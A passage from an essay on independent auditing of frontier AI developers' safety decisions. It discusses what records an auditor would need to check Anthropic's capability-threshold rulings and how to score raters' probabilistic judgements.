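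Current reviews of Anthropic's reports can influence later decisions, but they come after the company has made the decisions under review. Once its executives have approved a report, Anthropic gives it to the board and the Trust, sends it to reviewers within a week, and asks for comments within 30 days. METR's two reviews of the August report appeared about ten and twelve weeks after its publication.

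### What an auditor would need to record

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

An audit can check whether a company followed its procedure or whether its conclusion was right. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review of its main procedural commitments, but the review does not cover the substance of its decisions. An auditor who checked only procedure might have approved the Opus 4.6 survey, since Anthropic asked its staff, recorded their answers and followed up on the unusual ones.

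An auditor would first need the exact threshold in force on the day of the decision to judge the substance. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. It clarified in one that doubling the rate of progress meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Some companies also keep separate documents for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to address legal requirements in California and the European Union, while its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for its decisions.

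The auditor would also need each rater's first answer, written down before any discussion, along with the evidence that person had seen. If an answer changed, the file should record who had contacted the rater and why. For safeguards, a record that the software was running matters more than a description of how it works. Companies would also have to keep the files on models they held back, because the auditor couldn't tell from approvals alone how strict the raters were.

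Raters should give percentages instead of a yes or no. With yes-or-no answers, two people who each rate 95 percent of models as below the threshold will agree on about 90 percent of models by chance alone, so a high rate of agreement would mean little. An auditor can also compare percentages with later events. The usual score is the squared difference between the rater's probability that the model had reached the threshold and the outcome, which is 1 if it had and 0 if it had not. For a model that had not, a rater who said 45 percent scores about 0.20, and one who said 1 percent scores 0.0001. The Opus 4.6 survey would have recorded both as the same answer.

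Learning from outcomes will still be slow. If an auditor rechecks 20 ratings of "below the threshold" and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as 14 percent. Finding no mistakes in 60 ratings pooled from several developers would lower that limit to 5 percent, but the developers would first have to define their thresholds in the same way.
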